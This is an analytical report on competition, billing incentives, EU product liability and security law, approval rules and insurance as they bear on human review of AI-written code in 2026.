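A firm that dislikes its supplier's prices or review tools can leave only if it has a good alternative. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI received most of what companies spent on AI coding products, and both offered machine review. A supplier that came to dominate the market could affect human review by raising the price of generating code or by making its own reviewer the easiest to use.

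### Who makes the tools

Companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding products by September 2026, according to *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures' annual study of corporate AI spending. Spending on model developers' own agents had grown from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other products had grown 2.9-fold to $10 billion. In *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, Rojas (2026) attributes the $24 billion to Claude Code and Codex, giving the two products about 70% of the market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures combine a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers with its own estimates, so they are only a rough guide.

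凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites a tracking firm's estimate that Claude Code was earning about $15 billion a year in August. If that is right, Claude Code has around 44% of Menlo's total and Codex about a quarter, though the two estimates use different methods.

The independent companies' share is probably smaller than it looks. Rojas lists Cursor first among them, but Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts Cursor's revenue at roughly $4 billion a year. Counting that revenue under companies that develop models would bring their total to about $28 billion, or 82% of the market.

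| Tool | Owner | Models it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Several companies', including OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Cursor | SpaceX | Its own, xAI's Grok and other companies' |

The largest remaining independents include Factory and Cognition, which makes Devin and owns the code editor Windsurf.

Shares by use are harder to establish. Amplifying counts commits and pull requests on public GitHub that carry an agent's mark. Claude Code had 83% of them at the end of November, up from 77% in its August edition. But Claude Code marks its work by default, whereas Codex leaves no public mark when it runs on a developer's own machine, and most of Cursor's work appears under the developer's name. The ranking also depends on what is counted, since Codex leads Claude Code by 5.1 million to 4.2 million in pull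 requests that agents have opened themselves since tracking began.

Public code is also weak evidence about large companies. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an investor's survey, found that GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool in big enterprises. Amplifying puts Copilot's paid users at 4.7 million. If each paid the Business price of $19 a month, they would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, or 3% of Menlo's total. Copilot can therefore reach more large firms than its rivals and still have a small share of the money.

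### Where market power comes from

The most obvious source of a supplier's power is having the best model. In an interview quoted in Sacra's *Coding Models Give Labs Pricing Power*, Zach Lloyd, who runs the coding tool Warp, says that a company with a clearly better coding model "will have pricing power". Such a company could charge independent tools more, or keep its best model for its own products.

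In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a rival's tool, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and would not provide future models such as Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. A wish to weaken a competitor would also explain the decision, but the announcement is not evidence that OpenAI had this motive.

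Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the editor. In both cases, customers lost access to models they had been using because the tool's ownership had changed or was expected to. Such cuts make it harder to have one company's model write a change and another's review it in the same tool.

The Cursor case also shows the limits of this power. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of the tool's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). Cursor also had a replacement in Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July.

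Control of the platform where developers merge code is another advantage. GitHub decides what counts as an approval there, and it now lets administrators count Copilot's. Model developers depend on other companies' platforms as well. About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public.)

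A supplier can also charge less for its own tool than a rival pays for the same model. In the earlier example, a $100 subscription covered tokens with a list price of $200. If those tokens cost the supplier $60, it made $40 on the subscription, but it would have made $140 by selling them to an independent tool. That tool would have to charge its own customer at least $200 to avoid a loss. The discount makes commercial sense only if a direct customer is worth more to the supplier later. Anthropic's paused plan to stop its subscription allowances from covering other companies' apps would have created this kind of price difference, although limiting expensive automated use would be reason enough for such a plan.

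Switching costs could also keep a firm with its current supplier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months, but that Claude Code is hard to remove once a firm has built it into its automated testing and compliance procedures. Rojas makes the same point about review processes designed around one model. This is plausible, since a team that has written detailed review instructions for one product would have to test them again on another. But neither source measures these switching costs.

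Recent history suggests that customers aren't strongly attached to their suppliers. In September 2025, Codex accounted for about 82,000 marked pull requests a week on public GitHub and Claude Code for 7,700. By late November 2026, Codex had 286,000 and Claude Code 1.9 million. The order might change again. The tracking firm estimates that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August and Claude Code by 5.2%.

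### What the seller gains from faster review

Anthropic now earns most of its revenue from usage-based billing, which brought in $13.06 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the company's S-1. Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is also moving toward usage-based billing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that every per-user business in the company will become "a per user and usage business".

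Under metered billing, slow human review limits how many tokens a firm can usefully buy. The team in the earlier illustration has 100 hours a week for review and spends 45 minutes on each change. If it generates only what it can review, it makes 133 changes a week and pays its supplier $5 for each, or $665 in total. Suppose the supplier then sells the team a machine reviewer for another $5 per change, and the human reviewers trust it enough to halve the time they spend on each change. The team can now make 266 changes a week, and the supplier receives $2,660, four times as much as before.

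The supplier gets the same $2,660 whether the machine reviewer catches enough faults to make faster reading safe or merely makes people feel safe. If it only makes them feel safe, the firm and its users bear the extra damage. This is an inference from how customers pay, and there is no direct evidence that any supplier has designed a reviewer to encourage skimming. The example also exaggerates the limit. At the Jellyfish firms, developers kept producing changes while the queue grew, so suppliers were selling some tokens for work that nobody had reviewed yet. But a manager who sees unmerged changes piling up has a good reason to cut the token budget.

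Metered billing can also give sellers a reason to favour thorough machine review, because a deeper review uses more tokens and each finding may lead the coding agent to use more on a repair. This motive could explain why GitHub changed its default from Lite to Balanced reviews, but so could a wish to catch more faults. A metered seller gains most from checking that uses many tokens and little human time. Such checking could be excellent, or it could produce many minor comments that agents then fix at the customer's expense.

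Under a flat rate, the seller pays for machine review and earns nothing extra from it. If each of the 266 reviews takes $2 of computing, the seller spends $532 a week on them, and it also has to serve twice as many coding tasks. It would do better to offer a short review, limit the number of reviews or charge for them separately, as Cognition did when it began charging for a reviewer it had given away. Slow human review can even save a flat-rate seller money, because developers who are waiting for colleagues may start fewer tasks. But a useful machine reviewer may persuade subscribers to stay.

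Customers' ability to leave should also discourage careless review. Suppose a supplier earns $50,000 a year from a customer with a careful reviewer and would earn $75,000 with a faster, laxer one, but loses the customer and all of that year's income if a serious fault gets through. The lax reviewer is more profitable only if the chance of losing the customer is below one in three. That chance might be 40% when leaving is easy, but only 10% when leaving would take months of work, and then the supplier could profit from the lax reviewer. Concentration can therefore lower the quality of review, even if prices stay the same, by making it harder for customers to leave.

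An independent company that sells only machine review also benefits when customers generate more code. But it loses no coding revenue when it rejects a change, and it can win customers by showing them faults that the big suppliers' reviewers missed.

### If a monopolist raised prices

Suppose one supplier had the only model good enough for serious programming. Economic theory predicts that it would keep raising its price as long as customers cut their use by less, in percentage terms, than the price rose. The earlier team makes 200 changes a week at $5 of tokens each. With an elasticity of −0.3, its response would be:

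| Token cost per change | Changes a week | Supplier's revenue | Changes beyond human review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 | $1,000 | 67 |
| $10 | 162 | $1,620 | 29 |
| $20 | 132 | $2,640 | 0 |

At four times the original price, the supplier sells fewer tokens but earns more. Reviewers have just enough time to keep up, unless the firm cuts their hours to pay for the tokens. Review pressure eases only because the team produces less software, and some of the software it no longer produces would have been worth having.

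The supplier couldn't raise its price forever, because eventually a human developer or a weaker model would become a better buy and demand would start to fall faster. A monopolist might also charge less per token for routine fixes than for difficult changes. Reviewers would then get little relief from the routine changes that fill much of their queue.

There is little evidence of monopoly pricing so far. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes costs such as pay in shares, fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 11% in the third (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). One would not expect the margin to fall at a company free to set its prices, though spending on research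 and new models also affects it.

Higher bills can also come from higher costs. LeadDev cites internal documents suggesting that the cost of serving Copilot customers nearly doubled between January and April 2026. The move to metered billing would therefore have made sense for GitHub even in a competitive market.

### If a monopolist bundled its own reviewer

A dominant supplier might instead keep code generation cheap and bundle its own reviewer with it. It would sell more tokens, and its customers would have less reason to try a competitor. Anthropic already treats some free use as a way to win business, since it records the computing cost of that use under sales and marketing.

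Economic theory gives another reason for a low combined price. Suppose a firm would make 200 changes a week if generation and machine review were free, and ten fewer for each dollar of their combined price per change. Ignoring running costs, a company that sold both would earn most by charging $10 in total, and the firm would make 100 changes. If two separate monopolists sold them, each would earn most by charging about $6.67. The total would rise to about $13.33 and the firm would make about 67 changes, because neither seller would consider how its own price reduced the other's sales. Companies that sell machine review face more competition than this, so customers could gain from bundling, but by less than in this example.

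A monopolist could have its own model write a change and approve it on a platform the company controlled. Parts of this arrangement already exist. GitHub supplies the platform, a coding agent and a reviewer whose approval a project can count, but Copilot uses models from several developers, so the same model won't always write and review a change. Anthropic said in May that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to 凤凰网. The company also runs its reviewer on nearly all its own pull requests, though that reviewer comments on changes and doesn't approve them.

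A bundled reviewer would probably be an improvement for the changes that nobody would have read. If 67 changes a week go unreviewed and 5% have a serious defect, about 3.4 serious defects reach users each week. A bundled reviewer that catches 40% of them would reduce that to 2.0.

The harder decision concerns the changes that people do read. With a 5% chance of a $4,000 defect and a human reviewer who catches 60% of what remains, the value of the human review depends on the machine:

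| Share of serious defects the machine catches | Value of a human review afterwards | Cost of the human review | Better choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $72 | $75 | Drop it |
| 20% | $96 | $75 | Keep it |

A firm's choice about review depends on whether the machine reviewer catches 40% of defects or only 20%. The supplier can study results across thousands of customers, while each firm sees only its own failures. Under metered billing, the supplier also earns more if customers believe the higher figure. The lower figure is more likely when the same model writes and reviews the code, because it tends to overlook the same problems in both roles.

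A firm could protect itself by also buying another company's reviewer. If the bundled reviewer catches 40% of defects and a rival's catches 40% of the rest, the second review is worth $48 and might cost $5, so it is worth buying even though the first is free. But a manager who sees that a machine has already reviewed every change may not look for another reviewer, and if too few customers pay for independent reviewers, the companies that sell them may close. An independent review company that used the dominant supplier's model would also be paying its competitor and could lose access, as Cursor's customers found.

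The supplier could raise its prices later. By then its customers might have moved experienced reviewers to other work and trained few new ones, so they couldn't quickly return to human review. Low early prices could make the later increase more profitable. This strategy is speculative, but customers could lose their review skills even if no one planned it.

A dominant tool might also spread whatever review practices its design encourages. Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, in public projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. Nearly all the changes by Cursor and Copilot had one, but most of those by Codex and Devin didn't. If product design caused the difference, the amount of human review would depend heavily on which tool won the market. But the difference may come from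 the customers, since companies that already require approvals may be more likely to buy Copilot. The sample for each agent is also small.

### What stands in the way of a monopoly

Open-weight models limit how much any supplier can charge. Their share of American companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, although their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. The threat to closed models is strongest for routine work, where a weaker model may be good enough. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). But spending on open models is itself concentrated, with 61% going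 to one family, Moonshot AI's Kimi. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a published model, though, so its developer can't easily cut off existing users.

Tools that can switch between models also weaken suppliers. Warp uses several providers and lets customers bring their own model. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* cites a March 2026 survey in which 56% of enterprises used OpenAI's models and 48% used Claude, counting all uses, not only coding. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some firms must use both, and probably many do. A firm with two contracts can move work when one supplier raises its price, and it can have one supplier's model review code written by the other's.

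The leading suppliers' rivals can also afford to compete for years. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all have coding products, and Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. He attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to better models from competitors. Rivals have been quick to exploit mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI engineers publicly mocked Anthropic when it confused customers over Claude Code's pricing in April 2026. Customers can also buy less. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. Forrester expects Anthropic to put cost efficiency ahead of new capabilities in the near term.

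Competition wouldn't necessarily reduce human reviewers' workload, however. Several rich companies may all sell code generation cheaply and include an AI reviewer, which would produce about as many changes as the bundling monopolist would. Human reviewers might even have less to do under a monopolist that raised prices. But competition does preserve customers' ability to choose an AI reviewer from a different company and to leave a supplier whose reviewer misses too much.

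In July 2024, before coding agents became common, the US Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They warned that large technology companies could use their control of distribution to extend their power into AI, and they favoured fair dealing, products that work together and a choice of suppliers. The statement was about AI in general, but GitHub raises the same issue because it runs the platform and sells an AI reviewer for it.

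The coding market is already highly concentrated by one standard measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. If two suppliers hold 70% of the market between them, the index is at least 35² + 35² = 2,450, and the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Authorities use the index to screen mergers, and a high figure doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law. An authority might also define the market differently, for example by including all AI sold to businesses.

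As Constantin explains, European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. The rules would be of little use to a firm that had built its review process around OpenAI's models in Cursor and then lost access to them.

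## Liability, approval rules and insurance

Token prices affect review only indirectly, but law and company rules can directly affect whether code gets reviewed. Liability makes a firm pay for more of the damage that faults in its software do to users, so each review saves the firm more money. An approval rule requires another person to approve each change before it is merged, even if skipping the review would save the firm money.

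### Two ways to change the decision

In the earlier example, a $75 review prevented $120 of losses, but a firm that bore only half the loss skipped it. Liability moves some of the users' half to the firm. How much it moves depends on what the law covers and how often users succeed in claiming:

firm's share = share it already bears + users' share × part the law covers × chance that users recover it

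Suppose the law covers 60% of the users' losses and they recover them 30% of the time. The firm's share of the losses rises from 50% to 59%, and the review is worth about $71 to the firm, still less than it costs. If easier rules of proof raise the chance of recovery to 50%, the firm's share becomes 65% and the review is worth $78, so the firm does it. A law that looks strict can therefore have no effect on review if few users can prove their claims.

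An approval rule works even when no user files a claim, but it also forces firms to review changes that don't need it. If a change has a 1% chance of the same $4,000 defect, a review prevents only $24 of losses on average. Reviewing 100 such changes would take 75 hours and cost $5,100 more than it saved.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends the EU's product liability rules to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

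A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had draft laws. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Where a country has no new law yet, an injured person generally can't use the directive to sue a private company. Products already on the market, including existing apps, also stay under the old rules unless a firm modifies them substantially.

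Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a security vulnerability can be enough to make it defective. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the firm was careless. The firm therefore can't defend itself by showing that somebody approved the change. Review protects it from a claim only if the reviewer catches the fault.

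The firm can't exclude this liability by contract. It also remains liable for defects it introduces later through updates, which is how most agent-written changes reach users. A company that develops a product or puts its name on it counts as the manufacturer, so it can't avoid a claim by pointing out that an agent wrote the code. Courts will probably have to decide whether the agent's supplier can be liable as well.

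The main weakness is in the kinds of damage that count. The directive compensates people for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy:

| Fault | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A heating app switches off a boiler and the pipes burst | Yes, for the damage to the home |
| A photo app destroys a customer's only copies | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
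| An online shop charges $2 too much for delivery | No |
| An online shop leaks customers' addresses | No, though data protection law may allow one |
| An accounting program destroys a company's records | No |

The directive therefore gives makers of heating apps and medical devices a much stronger reason to review changes than it gives an online shop, because it doesn't cover most of the shop's likely faults.

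The directive partly solves the problem of tracing the damage it covers. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, but doesn't have to identify which merged change caused the defect. Courts can order the firm to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If proof would still be excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. But people must first suspect the software, and a customer whose photos vanish may blame their phone.

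A firm can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant. As AI models get better at finding faults, this defence will probably become harder to use, because a claimant may be able to show that a widely available AI reviewer finds the defect in minutes. Reed Smith notes that countries can differ on this defence, and Finland excludes it altogether.

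The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which addresses a common worry that software liability would ruin volunteers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its faults, so a manufacturer that ships curl inside a television would be liable for curl's bugs. This protects curl's maintainers from claims, though it could also bring them more reports from companies that now have more to lose.

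Small software firms get less help. They can agree with a larger manufacturer that it won't recover compensation from them if their component fails, but they remain liable to the injured person. The manufacturer has little reason to agree unless it badly wants the component.

The European Commission proposed further rules on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for their return, while centre-right members argued that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

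### Security rules and their dates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software rather than compensating people harmed by them. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the rest applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Commission has proposed giving the bodies that write the technical standards two more months to meet their 2026 deadlines, but the dates in the law itself haven't changed, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

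A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month (The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026)). These duties also cover products that were on the market before the law applied, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

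Having to report exploited flaws makes it harder for a firm to fix them quietly and avoid the consequences. A firm that breaks the rules may face fines, recalls or a ban on selling the product, according to TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting*. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to test and review their products' security regularly. The law doesn't require a person to approve each change, so a firm could meet much of this duty with machine review and automated tests. The law covers apps but generally not a website on its own, so the online shop's checkout may again fall outside it.

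### Licence terms and American law

Elsewhere, who bears the loss often depends on the contract. Software licences commonly disclaim any promise that the product works and cap the supplier's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. If a shop pays $1,200 a year for a delivery-fee plug-in that loses it $50,000 in sales, such a cap would leave the shop with at least $48,800 of the loss. Apart from any damage to its reputation, the plug-in's maker would lose at most $1,200, so it would have little financial reason to pay for careful review.

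American law generally enforces these terms between businesses, although it limits them more when a product injures someone. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and they usually reject product liability claims for purely financial losses. The law may be changing, as a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed in May 2025. But that case followed a teenager's death, so it offers little help to a business whose accounts are wrong.

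A European online shop with a faulty plug-in would still depend mainly on its contract, as an American one would, because the new directive also leaves out financial losses and damage to businesses. Large customers can negotiate better terms. They can also ask suppliers to prove that they check their work, which is one reason many software firms undergo security audits.

### Approval rules inside firms

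SOC 2 is a widely used audit in which an outside accountant examines whether a firm's security controls are well designed and whether the firm follows them. The audit criteria include authorising, testing and approving changes, but each firm writes its own controls. Many firms require someone other than the author to approve each code change. A firm that has this rule but skips review can fail to get a clean audit report and lose customers who insist on one, even if no user is harmed.

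Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, requires human review of every change under its SOC 2 controls. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier but only about 40% more engineers, which works out to about 43% more pull requests per engineer. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, described a massive and growing backlog. Staff were debating whether a person could approve a change on the basis of a review by a separate instance of Claude.

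An approval like that might satisfy the written control, but the person would add almost nothing to the machine's review. Fong-Jones also warned that people who review code all day become tired and "start stamping" everything, which is the problem Monperrus sees in mandatory human approval. An auditor can use a sample of records to check that the author and the approver were different people, but not whether the approver read the code.

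Some Honeycomb teams meet the requirement without a queue by having several engineers guide an agent together, so that more than one person follows the change as it develops. The engineers learn how the code works, but this can take more labour than separate review. If three people spend an hour on a change that one person could have directed in an hour and another reviewed in 45 minutes, the change takes three hours of labour instead of one and three-quarters. People who write the instructions together may also share the same misunderstanding. Honeycomb has found that the method works best for new projects.

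A stricter rule requires a senior engineer to approve AI-written changes. Amazon is not a confirmed example, as it denied reports that it had adopted such a rule after its outages in March 2026. According to CNBC's account of internal documents, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments involving the most critical parts of its retail site, and acknowledged that it hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI (Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the company could add checks to critical systems without adopting a general rule for AI-assisted code.

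Limiting the rule to critical systems would make sense. Suppose ten junior developers each submit eight AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper review takes 45 minutes. If a senior engineer had to approve every change, the reviews would take 60 hours a week. If the rule covered only changes to payments or logins, and those were a tenth of the total, they would take six. Once agents write most changes, a rule for AI-written code would be almost as broad as a rule for all code. The narrower rule would also be easier to enforce, because a firm can see which files a change affects, while a developer can hide that an agent wrote it.

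Approval rules work best alongside some consequence for bad approvals. To find bad approvals, a firm could have a second reviewer reread a random sample of approved changes. A very small firm may find even the basic rule impractical, since a developer who works alone has nobody else to approve a change. It could pay an outsider to review its riskiest changes, but that person would have to learn the code first.

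### Insuring AI-written code

Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move from companies that produce AI work to companies that can guarantee its results. In this business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", a supplier or insurer would charge for the work and promise to pay if it goes wrong. In his interview with Murray, Catalini said the winners would be companies that "understand the risks and can underwrite them". Catalini and colleagues also recommend liability laws that make firms pay for rare but very large losses, so that careful firms don't lose business to reckless ones.

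A guarantee could give buyers information they can't easily get today. Suppose one supplier's agent charges $5 in tokens for a change with a 5% chance of a $4,000 defect, and another charges $20 for a change with a 2% chance of the same defect. If each supplier also had to cover the expected damage, the first would have to charge at least $205 and the second only $100. A supplier would also lose money by selling a reviewer that only made customers feel safe, because it would pay for the faults the reviewer missed.

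Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell coding agents, already promise to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over AI output. Their standard terms include no similar promise to pay when the code has a bug.

Insurers have begun both to cover AI and to exclude it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started the same year with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using optional clauses from Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry. None of these products sets a price for the risk of merging an unreviewed change.

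Firms may also have gaps in their existing insurance, and a software firm could discover only after a claim that its ordinary policy doesn't cover a fault in agent-written code. Reed Smith advises firms to check their product, cyber and professional policies, including the exclusions and the cover for lost data, against the new European rules.

Insurance can also weaken a firm's reason to review code. If a policy pays the whole loss and the premium stays the same, the firm saves nothing by spending $75 on a review. Insurers can counter this by making the firm bear part of each loss. If the firm must pay the first $3,000 of a $4,000 loss, the review is worth $90 to it, more than the $75 cost. An insurer could also charge firms less if they review risky changes, but it would have to find out whether they read the code or only record approvals.

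Another reason coding agents are difficult to insure is that thousands of firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $20 million. But if all the losses would come from one flaw that the same model had put into every firm's code, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer would need far more money in reserve and would have to charge for holding it.

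Required insurance could still help with firms that are too small to pay for the damage they cause. If customers required a start-up to insure against all the damage it might do, the start-up would pay for that risk through its premium before anything went wrong. The premium would encourage better review only if the insurer could tell careful start-ups from careless ones, and an insurer with few past claims over agent-written code would have little evidence to judge by.
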